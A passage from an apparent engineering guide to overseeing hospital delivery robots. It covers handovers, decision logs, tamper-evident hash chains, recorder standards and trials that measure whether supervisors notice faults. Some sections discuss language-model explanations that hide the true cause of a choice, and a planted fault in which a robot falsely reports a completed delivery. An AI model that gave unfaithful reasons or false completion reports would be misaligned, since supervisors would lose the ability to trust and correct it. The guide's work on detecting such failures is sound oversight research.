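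A robot that asks for help should likewise stay where it is until the operator accepts control. Meijer and colleagues' police robot requests remote control when it detects a person or a chemical container, and the request itself hands control to the operator. If the operator is looking elsewhere, nobody is steering.

A person taking over needs to see more than the robot's camera view.

| What the incoming person must see | What could go wrong without it |
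|---|---|
| The robot's mode, speed and load | They take over a moving robot that they think has stopped |
| What each control will do once they take over | A joystick already pushed forward sends the robot into a wall |
| The task, and what has already failed | They repeat an attempt that damaged the load |
| Open questions, faults and blocked areas | They miss a robot that is waiting for an answer |
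| Promises to other people | They send a robot into a corridor that a colleague declared clear |

Promises are easily lost when shifts change, because they may exist only in the outgoing person's head. If Robot 7's supervisor had finished a shift at 10:15:20, ten seconds after speaking to the cleaner, the next supervisor would not have known why the reroute mattered, however clear the message about it. An entry on the map, "South corridor clear until 10:30, promised to cleaner", would still be visible after the change of shift.

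The handover itself can follow four steps:

1. The outgoing person offers control and remains responsible.
2. The incoming person checks the summary and accepts.
3. The system checks that the controls are safe to transfer, then the robot confirms its new controller.
4. Both screens show the new name.

The third step would have revealed the mismatched levers that shut off the drone's fuel near Nogales. If any step fails, control stays with the outgoing supervisor. The stop button should work from both consoles throughout the handover. Handing over the whole fleet would take four minutes at 20 seconds per robot, so the incoming supervisor could accept the routine robots as a group and individually confirm only those with a fault, a question or a promise.

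### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn a robot's records into clear sentences and answer questions the designers did not foresee, but it can also write equally clear sentences that have no basis in the records. Besch and colleagues gave the same language model a photo and some general background, but not the robot's records, and told it to answer as if it were the robot. The model did considerably worse on all three tests without the records. A supervisor reading only the answers would have had no obvious way to tell which came from the records.

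A language model can explain a robot's decision from its records if they contain the actual cause. For example, a conventional route planner marks the north corridor as blocked and then picks another, so the language model only has to reword that. But if a language or vision model chose the route, there may be no record of why, and asking it for a reason produces more text that may not give the actual cause.

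In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may explain themselves better, but a sensible explanation still doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the choice. Engineers can check a reason by changing it in simulation. If a robot reports that it rerouted because of a bed, it should stop rerouting when they remove the bed.

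For stops, reroutes and requests for help, a fixed sentence template filled in from the planner's record is safer than free text. A language model can answer follow-up questions, provided each answer links to the record behind it and "no recorded reason" is allowed as an answer. Where no record exists, the display should label the text as a generated description so that the supervisor does not mistake it for a measured fact.

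### Robot 7's screen, before and after

The table compares what the supervisor could see about Robot 7 on the original screen and on a redesigned one at 10:15:52, two seconds after the robot decided to reroute.

| Question | Original screen | Redesigned screen |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control? | Not shown | "Robot" |
| What mode is it in? | "Delivering to Ward 4" | "Driving to Ward 4" |
| What has changed? | Nothing marked | "10:15:50: south corridor (was north)" |
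| What will it do next? | The old line through the north corridor | The new line, and "Enters south corridor at 10:16:20" |
| Why? | Not shown | "Bed blocking north corridor" |
| How sure is it? | A dot with no age or accuracy | "Position within 3 metres" |

Showing all six answers for all 12 robots would put 72 items on the screen. Instead, each robot with nothing new could have one line showing its mode and next stop, while Robot 7's entry moves to the top of the list and expands.

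A supervisor busy with Robot 3 could still miss the change during the 30 seconds before Robot 7 enters the south corridor. The redesigned map therefore also lets the supervisor mark a corridor as occupied, and robots must then request permission before entering it.

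## Logging decisions, states and what the operator saw

Suppose the hospital investigates Robot 7's encounter with the cleaner using only the robot's log. The log shows that the robot reported its position every second, including ten seconds in the south corridor, and that no stop command arrived. An investigator could easily conclude that the supervisor ignored good information, because the log doesn't show that the supervisor's map still had the route going through the north corridor.

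### Recording the screen as well as the robot

A robot's log can show the robot's true state and the messages it sent, but not what the operator could see. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a proposed framework for accidents involving robots that work among people, would have the robot's recorder store touches on its screen and what the screen displayed. In the framework's example, that screen is on the robot's chest. A fleet supervisor's screen is in another room, so the control room needs its own log.

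The interface log should record what the screen displayed, including the age of each value and which robot's panel was open, and what the supervisor did, such as opening a message, pressing "stop" or marking a corridor as occupied. The supervisor's browser should write this log, because the server may send a new route that a frozen map never displays.

The browser can save the displayed values instead of a video of the screen. If a snapshot of all 12 robots takes 5 kB, one snapshot a second comes to 144 MB a shift, while video at 4 megabits a second would take 14.4 GB. Engineers need the same version of the display software to redraw the screen from the values, and an occasional screenshot lets them check that the redrawn screen is right.

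Even a perfect copy of the screen doesn't show what the supervisor noticed, because people leave messages unread and click "OK" by reflex. The log is more useful for establishing what the supervisor could not have learned from the screen, which is anything that never appeared on it.

### The decision record

A **decision record** is a log entry for one choice a robot makes. The table shows how the record of Robot 7's reroute might look, with invented version numbers.

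| Field | Robot 7's reroute | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:15:50.0, robot's clock within 0.3 s of the control room's | Places the choice among other events |
| Robot | Robot 7 | Links the record to the right telemetry |
| Software version | Planner 4.2, map 31 | Lets engineers repeat the choice |
| Mode before and after | Driving, Driving | Reveals mode changes that nobody commanded |
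| Options considered | Keep waiting at the bed, or take the south corridor | Shows whether the robot had a safer option |
| Choice | South corridor | Can be compared with the route on the map |
| Inputs relied on | Laser scans of the bed since 10:15:30, and a map with no corridor marked as occupied | Shows what the robot had no data about |
| Confidence | Position within 3 metres, bed present in every scan | Separates a doubtful choice from a clear one |
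| Announced? | No. The supervisor's map still showed the north corridor | Shows whether the operator could have known |
| Acknowledged? | No message to acknowledge | Shows whether the operator responded |
| Measured outcome | Entered the south corridor at 10:16:20, and obstacle sensors stopped it at 10:16:30 | Shows what the choice led to |

The robot cannot fill in every field in the log. It has no access to the supervisor's map, so the control room has to add what the map showed. The planner should log its options while it is choosing, because a list that another program compiles afterwards is only a guess.

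The robot should save the first part of the record before it moves. The acknowledgement and the outcome can follow as separate entries with the same record number. If it saved everything at the end, a crash before then would leave no record of the decision that led to it.

### Who knew what, and when

An investigator can use the robot's log and the control room's log together to reconstruct what happened in the two and a half minutes from the robot's departure to when it stopped.

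| Time | Robot 7 | Supervisor's map | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | Leaves for Ward 4 | North route, correct | |
| 10:15:10 | Driving | North route, correct | Takes the cleaner's call and checks the south corridor |
| 10:15:30 | Stops at the bed | North route, correct | Has Robot 3's panel open |
| 10:15:50 | Chooses the south corridor | North route, now wrong | Has Robot 3's panel open |
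| 10:16:20 | Enters the south corridor | North route, wrong, with the dot off the line | Has Robot 3's panel open |
| 10:16:30 | Stops behind the cleaner | North route, wrong | Has Robot 3's panel open |

The timeline shows that the new route never reached the supervisor's map and the cleaner's call never reached the robot. It cannot show whether the supervisor saw the dot leave the line. The hospital's phone system can confirm when the call took place, but the investigator has to ask the two people what they said.

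*Robot Accident Investigation* uses **why-because analysis** to find causes in such a timeline. The investigator tests each suspected cause by asking whether the accident would still have happened without it. The analysis includes "unevents", things that should have happened but did not, such as Robot 7's missing message. Ordinary logs don't record events that never happened, but an "Announced? No" entry makes the omission searchable.

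In the framework's fictional example, an elderly woman named Rose falls at home and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. The robot's data show that it had lost its connection to the home's central hub and had asked aloud for help several times. The investigators conclude that Rose most likely did not understand the problem. A log that recorded only "user notified" would have hidden this, so a decision record needs separate fields for the announcement and the response.

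### Making the clocks agree

A wrong clock can make logged events appear in the wrong order. Suppose the supervisor pressed "stop" at 10:16:28 by the control room's clock, and the robot logged its obstacle stop at 10:16:30. The supervisor appears to have acted first. But if the robot's clock was three seconds fast, the sensors stopped the robot at 10:16:27, before the supervisor pressed "stop".

The control room can measure the difference by asking the robot for the time:

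1. It sends the request at 10:00:00.0.
2. The robot replies that its clock reads 10:00:03.3.
3. The reply arrives at 10:00:00.6.

If both messages took equally long, the robot read its clock at 10:00:00.3 by the control room's clock, so the robot's clock is 3.0 seconds fast. This estimate is off by at most 0.3 seconds, because the robot must have read its clock between the request and the reply. The Network Time Protocol, which most computers use to set their clocks, uses the same calculation. The control room has to repeat the measurement, since a clock that drifts by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day.

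The log should record the time from both the robot's clock and the recorder's. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), a draft standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder, has a field for each. The log should also keep records in the order the recorder wrote them. In one of the draft's examples, a "Run" command has a time about 11 seconds earlier than the record before it, and the same time as an earlier "Halt". This is probably a copying slip, and a reader can spot it only because the records are in sequence.

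### Keeping the minutes around an event

A robot can hold detailed data such as video in a **ring buffer**, a fixed amount of storage in which new data overwrite the oldest. When something triggers the recorder, it copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for a set time. European Union rules for crash recorders in cars use the term "capture" for the first stage, in which the recorder stores data temporarily and updates them at regular intervals.

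The recorder has to save enough data from before the trigger. A seven-second window, which may suit a car crash, would have started at 10:16:23 for Robot 7, long after the reroute. The robot departed 150 seconds before the stop and the cleaner called 80 seconds before it, so a hospital might save data from three minutes before each trigger to one minute after.

Hard stops, bumps, lost links and presses of the stop button are obvious triggers for saving data. None of them would occur if a robot put samples in the wrong fridge, so staff also need a "save this" button. Decision records and the screen log take up so little space that the system can save them continuously.

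If a robot goes back to work after an accident, its new recordings can overwrite the data from the accident. Video and telemetry from one robot fill a 64 GB memory card in about 35 hours, or a little over four shifts, and then new data replace the oldest. Someone has to lock or copy the accident data before that happens.

The log also has to survive whatever went wrong. A robot loses anything still in working memory when its power fails, so it should write each decision record to permanent storage immediately and send a copy to the control room. The recorder needs a small battery of its own so that it can log a power failure. Storing each record's length and a checksum (a short code calculated from the data) with it makes it possible to tell whether the robot finished writing the record.

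Whether crash recorders in cars need fire-resistant storage was still unresolved in February 2026, according to the meeting notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). A hospital robot is more likely to be exposed to spilled water than to fire, and keeping a copy of its log in the control room protects the data from both.

### Exposing later edits

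After an accident, somebody may want to change "Announced? No" to "Yes". A **hash chain** makes this detectable. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short code, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different code. Each record includes a code calculated from its own contents and the previous record's code:

code of record 500 = hash(record 500 + code of record 499)

If someone alters record 1,204 of the shift's 3,840, its code changes and record 1,205 no longer matches. That person could hide the change by recalculating the 2,636 later codes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The control room should therefore send the latest code every ten minutes to a server that another department or company runs. Altering any record older than the last code sent would then produce a code that doesn't match the server's copy.

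Winfield and colleagues' draft gives each record only a checksum from a non-cryptographic hash function. The checksum catches accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new one. A good hash chain can show that nobody has changed a record since the robot wrote it, but it cannot show that the record was true when written.

The chain can contain the code of each video file instead of the video itself, so the hospital can delete the video on schedule without breaking the chain.

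### How much to keep

The example fleet's robots record ten telemetry messages a second, each of 1 kB, more than they need to send to the map. The sizes for one 8-hour shift are:

| Data | Calculation | One shift | Five years of daily shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision records | 3,840 × 2 kB | 8 MB | 14 GB |
| Screen log | 28,800 seconds × 5 kB | 144 MB | 263 GB |
| Telemetry | 12 robots × 10 a second × 28,800 seconds × 1 kB | 3.5 GB | 6.3 TB |
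| Video | 12 robots × 4 megabits a second × 28,800 seconds | 170 GB | 315 TB |

Video takes up about 98% of the storage space. Five years of decision records would fit on a cheap memory stick, so cost is no reason to discard them. The hospital could keep telemetry for a few months and video only around events. Ten four-minute clips a shift take up 1.2 GB, less than 1% of the full video.

CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that rules for new recorders in automated vehicles would needlessly inflate cloud storage costs if they required too much data retention. Although the suppliers have an interest in lighter rules, their argument holds for the hospital fleet's continuous video, but not for its decision records.

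### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who researches responsible technology, proposed a flight recorder for robots. They call it an **ethical black box** because they consider it irresponsible to put a robot among people without one. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* sets out their view that the law should require one in every robot.

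Under the 2022 draft standard, the recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands and actual movements, text commands and replies, and a numeric code for each decision, with an optional reason. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The suggested default is a sensor record every two seconds and a camera image every ten. A hospital robot at full speed would travel 3 metres between sensor records and 15 metres between images, so the hospital would need shorter intervals.

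*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) makes the decision field optional, so a recorder could comply without logging any decisions. It also has no standard field for what a remote supervisor's screen shows, although a manufacturer could record that in one of the fields left open for its own use. Winfield describes the draft as incomplete because it covers only the data and their format.

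Researchers have tried such recorders in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes two accidents that volunteers acted out in Bristol in February 2024 with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer lift. A laptop stored 12 values a second from the exoskeleton's muscle sensors and elbow joints. In the story, Paul, a warehouse worker, scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Paul then goes back to work alone, and a box drops on his face. Two investigators who had not seen any of this interviewed the people involved and read the data.

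They were confident that the exoskeleton had lost power in the second accident, because every value had dropped to zero when Paul fell. They could not determine whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The data showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle readings out of the log.

The exercise doesn't measure how much the data helped, because the team had planned the power cut and nobody investigated the same accidents without the recorder. After the unplanned fault, the investigators recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors. A recorder should also log sensor failures, as the European Union requires of crash recorders in cars. Otherwise an investigator may mistake missing data for a lack of movement.

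RoboTIPS, the project that ran the exercise, had earlier staged investigations involving a care robot and a toy dog. It reports that the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in both. None of the three scenarios had a remote supervisor, so the exercises did not test whether a screen log can reveal a false belief.

### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is. It defines five levels for each group with an interest in the system, including users, certifiers and investigators, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. In a draft that circulated before publication, the levels for accident investigators were:

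1. a device that records and replays the robot's surroundings before and during an accident;
2. a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs;
3. a log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions;
4. the reasons for those decisions;
5. tools that help investigators visualise the log.

A robot complied with the draft if it reached level 1 for only one group, so a buyer learns very little from the claim "complies with IEEE 7001". A hospital should ask which level a robot reaches for investigators, who would need at least level 3 to find Robot 7's reroute. It should ask for the supervisor's screen log separately, because none of the level definitions includes it.

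### Recorders in automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require vehicles to carry a "data storage system for automated driving" (UN News, 2026). Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the rules take two forms. UN Regulation No. 185 is binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, a parallel text, covers the United States, Canada and China, which each decide whether and how to put it into national law.

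The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the starting date for the rules, while WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date about a month after adoption. January is more plausible for the binding regulation, because governments normally have six months to object to such a regulation.

Under April 2026 guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the recorder logs when the driving system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for, or falls back to a safer state. It also stores a detailed series of measurements around a collision. A correction to the draft regulation that month made images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after.

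GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that the data must be retrievable through a publicly standardised interface, and that the vehicle's display must be able to show when automated driving was on. Investigators can then read the data without the manufacturer's private tools. A hospital should demand the same access from its robot supplier.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

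For machinery in the European Union, point 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation sets two recording duties.

| What the machine must record | Which machinery | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Data about interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the machine went on the market or into service | Machinery generally | Five years after the upload |
| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems | Machinery with self-evolving behaviour that can work at varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

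Both logs exist "exclusively" to show a national authority, when it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets Annex III. The regulation does not define "intervention". Point 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, uses the word for interference with hardware or software, so "intervention" probably doesn't include every press of a stop button.

Robot 7's reroute could fall outside both duties. Choosing a corridor is not an upload of safety software, and a conventional route planner is neither self-evolving nor obviously a safety system. A supplier could also cite the word "exclusively" as a reason not to share its compliance logs. A hospital that wants decision records should use the purchase contract to require a separate log for them, with its own purposes and retention periods.

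### Using logs before anyone is hurt

A supervisor finishing a shift will not read 3,840 decision records, but software can group them into a summary. A line such as "North corridor blocked 14 times, 11 of them by beds" gives the hospital a reason to park beds elsewhere. The summary can also list open questions and occupied corridors for the handover.

Software can also compare the screen log with the robot's measurements while the robot is moving. It could, for example, raise an alert when a robot is more than 5 metres from the route on the supervisor's map. If Robot 7 had left the line as soon as it turned, it would have covered 5 metres in 3.3 seconds, and the report would have taken up to 1.8 seconds to arrive. The alert would have sounded at about 10:15:55, with 35 seconds left, even though the robot never announced the reroute. A robot that first drove back along its old line would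 trigger the alert later, so the software should also check the direction of travel.

Each week, staff can search the logs for near misses. A search for unannounced reroutes followed within a minute by an obstacle stop would find Robot 7's even if the cleaner never complained. These reviews matter because serious accidents often follow similar but harmless incidents. For example, the Coast Guard drone lost its engine two years before the crash near Nogales. A search finds only the patterns someone thought to look for, so staff should also replay a few randomly chosen half-hours.

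### Logging the robot without spying on the supervisor

A log of every click can show how quickly a supervisor answers, how often they pause and which robots they neglect. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, says that data collection must not become surveillance of operators. Surveillance is unfair, and it can also make the log less reliable. Supervisors who expect managers to rank them by response time will click "OK" before reading, and may stop reporting near misses.

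Yet without a screen log, Robot 7's supervisor would have had no evidence that the map was wrong. A hospital can keep that protection and limit misuse by agreeing a few rules with its staff:

- the log covers the screen and the controls, not the supervisor's face;
- managers may open one person's records only to investigate a specific event;
- supervisors can see their own records;
- nobody uses the log to rank or pay staff;
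- routine records lose the supervisor's name after a few weeks.

These limits can hinder an investigation, because without a camera the investigator may never learn whether the supervisor was looking at the screen. A camera is easier to justify in a test car travelling at 45 mph, where the operator has to watch the road continuously, than in a control room, where the supervisor may have a legitimate reason to be on the phone.

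### Stated reasons and real ones

A language model that chooses the route can also fill in the reason field, but its stated reason may not be the real one. The record, like the display, should label this text as generated and keep it separate from the inputs, which ordinary software can log without the model.

If a robot's model gives a bed as its reason for choosing the south corridor, engineers can test that reason by removing the bed and running the choice again. To do this, they need the exact model version, its instructions, the images it received and its settings. Because the model may answer differently each time, they should run it perhaps 20 times with the bed and 20 times without. If it chooses the south corridor just as often without the bed, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

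The images are too large for the 2 kB record, which can hold only links to them. Three 200 kB images for each choice would add 2.3 GB per shift. Keeping images only for the 6% of choices that the robots ask about or announce would reduce that to about 140 MB, but would have deleted the images behind Robot 7's silent reroute. It is safer to keep them all for a few weeks and then delete those that nobody has asked for.

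If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may retire that version before the investigation starts. The hospital would still have the explanation the model generated but could not test it, so the contract should require the supplier to keep old versions available for at least as long as the images are kept.

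## Testing whether operators' beliefs match the robot

A screen log can show that a new route reached the supervisor's map, but not that the supervisor understood it. To find out, testers have to ask supervisors what they believe, or watch what they do when something goes wrong. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, describes maintaining or improving situational awareness as a common requirement for systems under test. However, there is no single standard way to measure it. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, counted 38 different tools.

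### Three ways of asking

Endsley's own method is the **Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)**. For the hospital fleet it would work like this:

1. The supervisor runs the 12 robots in a simulator, as on a normal shift.
2. At a moment the supervisor cannot predict, the tester freezes the simulation and blanks the screens.
3. The supervisor answers questions at all three levels of awareness, such as "Which corridor is Robot 7 in?", "Why has Robot 3 stopped?" and "Which robot will need a lift next?"
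4. The tester compares the answers with the simulator's record, restarts the simulation and later freezes it again.

The screens have to be blank so the supervisor can't look up the answers. Each question needs a clear right answer and should be about something the supervisor has to know, so a goal-directed task analysis is a natural source of questions.

In the **Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM)**, the work continues and the screens stay on:

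1. The tester signals that a question is waiting.
2. The supervisor accepts it when ready.
3. The tester asks the question, then records whether the answer was right and how long it took.

When asked where Robot 7 is, a supervisor who already knows will answer at once. One who knows where to look will take a few seconds, and one who has lost track will take longer.

The **Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)** is a questionnaire that supervisors fill in afterwards. They rate the demand on their attention, the attention they had available and how well they understood the situation:

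score = understanding − (demand − supply)

On a seven-point scale, ratings of 6 for understanding, 5 for demand and 4 for supply give a score of 5. The tester never compares the ratings with the robots' true state. Robot 7's supervisor could honestly have given a 6 for understanding at 10:16:25, five seconds before the robot reached the cleaner.

### How sensitive the measures are

A useful measure should give different results for a good display and a bad one. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) found that SAGAT detected 94% of the differences researchers had expected, compared with 64% for SPAM and 73% for other questions asked during the work.

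The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended, for instance by freezing the scenario and analysing each question or level of awareness separately. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5%. Neither figure is the share of wrong beliefs that SAGAT catches. Both also depend on the researchers' expectations being right, because if they wrongly expected two displays to differ, a measure that correctly found no difference would count as insensitive.

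SPAM also harmed performance or increased workload in six of the 15 studies that checked, compared with none of 11 for SAGAT. But freezing the simulation may still affect awareness, because a supervisor who has just answered a question about lifts may watch them more closely for the rest of the session.

All the evidence for SAGAT's validity in *Measuring Situation Awareness* comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers, which reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it. The 2026 review still recommends SAGAT as the best current method.

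The case for SART is much weaker. Most studies that compared it with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation, and SART scores seem to reflect people's confidence and workload. People may also rate their awareness higher because a session went well. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside SAGAT, because together they can identify a supervisor who is confident but wrong.

Eye tracking requires no questions, but it shows only where someone looked. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant, four found a significant correlation.

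### How well awareness predicts performance

Researchers usually express this link as a correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, object that these averages left out results that were not statistically significant or close to it. When they included all 241 results reported in 38 of the same papers, whichever awareness measure had produced them, the average fell to 0.29.

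A larger meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance. Differences in awareness therefore account for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26² = 0.07). Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 87 studies, describes the link as moderate.

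A better SAGAT score is therefore only weak evidence that supervisors will stop the right robot in time. It is more useful for diagnosis because it can show, for example, that supervisors know where every robot is but don't know why two have stopped.

### Measuring awareness when nobody can freeze the robots

SAGAT requires testers to freeze the task, which they can do in a simulator but not in a working hospital. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* raises the same difficulty for real roads. SPAM's designers intended it for use while work continues, so SPAM or something like it suits a live fleet better, despite its lower sensitivity.

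Testers can ask their questions as part of the supervisor's normal work. For example, a colleague playing a cleaner could phone the supervisor and ask, "Is the south corridor clear?" The tester then checks the answer against the robots' logs, and nobody relies on the answer to enter the corridor. The supervisor already takes calls like this, so the question adds little work.

But a question also prompts the supervisor to check. Robot 7's supervisor answered correctly at 10:15:10, when the cleaner phoned. Nobody called back at 10:16:00. If somebody had, the supervisor would probably have looked at the dot and answered correctly again. Testers therefore also need to know whether supervisors notice a problem without a prompt.

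### A trial with three planted faults

In a **fault-injection trial**, testers deliberately cause a fault and record whether the operator notices. The transparency experiments mostly compared displays, whereas this trial tests the hospital's supervisors on its own system. Supervisors know that faults may occur during the trial, but not when or in which robot.

The testers plant one fault at a time while the supervisor handles normal deliveries and phone calls:

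- **A silent mode change.** Robot 4 is Held in front of a bed, and a porter is on the way to move it. The testers switch the robot to Waiting, so it will drive off when the path clears. Its label changes, but they suppress the highlight and the message.
- **A stale position.** Robot 9 stops sending its position while driving towards someone who is working in a corridor. Its dot stays where it was, and the map marks it as stale after 3.3 seconds.
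- **A false completion claim.** Robot 2 reports that it has put samples in a ward's fridge, but they are still on its tray. The screen shows "Reported done" and never changes to "Confirmed".

Each fault leaves some sign that the supervisor could find. If a fault left none, the testers would already know that the supervisor could not detect it, and the designers would have to fix the display before anyone ran a trial.

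The first trials should be run in a simulator. Later ones can use real robots in a closed corridor, with dummy samples, trained staff playing the porter and the cleaner, and a tester beside each robot with a physical stop button. Real trials are worth running because people may react differently in a simulator. One study in the 2026 review found that drivers reacted faster on real roads.

Testers can measure how long a supervisor takes to notice a fault by comparing the time of the fault in the robot's logs with the time the supervisor presses "stop", phones someone or tells the observer. Senaratne and colleagues describe a similar measure, "SA latency", which is the delay between a robot needing help and the operator realising it. Supervisors may notice a fault a few seconds before acting on it, so testers can ask them to think aloud, though talking may change how they work.

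Some sessions should contain no faults. Otherwise a supervisor who stopped every robot at the slightest doubt would get a perfect score while delaying many of the hospital's deliveries.

### How fast is fast enough

The pass limit for each fault is the time before harm minus the time needed to respond. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Fault | Time before harm | Time to respond | Must notice within |
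|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 4 switches from Held to Waiting | 60 s, when the porter moves the bed | 10 s to stop the robot and see it confirmed | 50 s |
| Robot 9's position goes stale | 40 s, when it reaches the person | 10 s to stop the robot and see it confirmed | 30 s |
| Robot 2 falsely reports a delivery | 30 min, when the samples spoil | 12 min for a porter to reach them | 18 min |

A trial counts as a miss if the supervisor notices the fault after the time limit. Testers should apply the limit to each trial, not to the average. If nine supervisors notice the stale position in 10 seconds and one takes 200, the average is 29 seconds, which looks like a pass, but in a real incident the tenth supervisor's robot would have reached someone.

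After a miss, the screen log shows whether the new label appeared, and the supervisor can explain what they thought the robot was doing. If they never saw the label, it may need to be more prominent. If they saw "Waiting" and took it to mean the robot would stay put, the label needs clearer wording or the supervisor needs better training.

### How many trials are enough

If supervisors notice the mode change in time in all 30 trials, the result still cannot rule out a miss rate of nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence. Supervisors who miss one mode change in ten would get through 30 trials without a miss 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ = 0.04).

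*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen. If an event has not happened in *n* cases, its highest plausible rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as | Missed faults, if the fault occurs once a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | About one a year |
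| 100 | 3% | About one every three years |
| 300 | 1% | About one every eight years |

Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a miss. A single miss in those 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no further misses, to bring it back to 1%.

These numbers apply to each kind of fault separately. A hospital that runs 100 clean trials of each of the three faults can claim a miss rate below 1% for that mixture, but only below 3% for any one of them. The 1% claim could also be wrong for real shifts if one kind of fault is much more common there than in the trial.

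### Repeating trials with the same few operators

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but ten supervisors who each face 30 faults do not provide 300 independent trials. A supervisor who understands the mode labels will probably pass all 30, so the later trials add little information.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by a **design effect**:

design effect = 1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation

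The correlation measures how similar each supervisor's results are across trials. At 0 the trials are independent, and at 1 each supervisor either notices every fault or misses every one. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and no misses.

| Supervisors | Trials each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1% |
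| 60 | 5 | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 87 | 3.5% |

Doubling the number of trials with the same ten people hardly helps, because their results can never be worth more than 100 independent trials, however often they repeat the test. If the correlation were 1, the results would be worth only ten independent trials, and the true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

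If no supervisor misses a fault, the misses can't be used to estimate the correlation between trials by the same supervisor. The times can help, because large, consistent differences between supervisors suggest that each supervisor's trials are far from independent. Bakdash and colleagues found that ten of the 38 papers they re-examined had analysed repeated measurements as if they were independent, which typically makes results look more certain than they are.

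Repeating the faults also teaches people what to look for. A supervisor who has seen four stale dots in a morning will watch for a fifth, but on the wards the next one might be months away. Spreading the faults over many uneventful shifts makes the test more realistic but slower.

Few hospitals have even 60 supervisors. A supplier could pool trials from several customers, provided they use the same software and similar working practices. A single hospital might be able to test 12 supervisors three times on each fault. At a correlation of 0.1, those 36 trials of each fault provide as much information as 30 independent ones, enough to show a miss rate below about 10%.

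### Measuring a mistaken idea of how the robot works

A supervisor may pass these trials and still misunderstand the robots in ways the three faults do not reveal. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried to measure such misunderstandings in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*. Their 150 participants taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle by showing it coloured shapes, and wrote down what they meant to teach it. A language model matched each stated intention to the concepts the robot could learn.

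mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the person intended ÷ all learned concepts)

The score is 0 if everything the robot learned was intended, and 1 if none of it was or the robot learned nothing. People who received feedback based on this score taught the robot better than those who received feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

One of the paper's examples does not fit the formula. A participant tries to teach "different shapes and colors", and the robot learns only the colours. The paper gives a mismatch of 0.5, but the formula gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, because it leaves out anything the person meant to teach but the robot didn't learn. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5.

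This is the more dangerous kind of mismatch for a supervisor, because the supervisor believes the robot can do something it cannot. The score also covers what people think a robot has learned, not what it is doing now. The hospital could use a simpler version, a quiz with questions such as "Will a Held robot move when its path clears?" and "Will a robot tell you if it changes corridor?" Three wrong answers out of ten would give a mismatch of 0.3. Richter and colleagues' results suggest reviewing the wrong answers with the supervisor instead of only reporting the score.

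### Checks once the robots are in service

Trials cover the faults that testers thought of. In daily use, a hospital can watch for signs of others.

| What to count | What an increase may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
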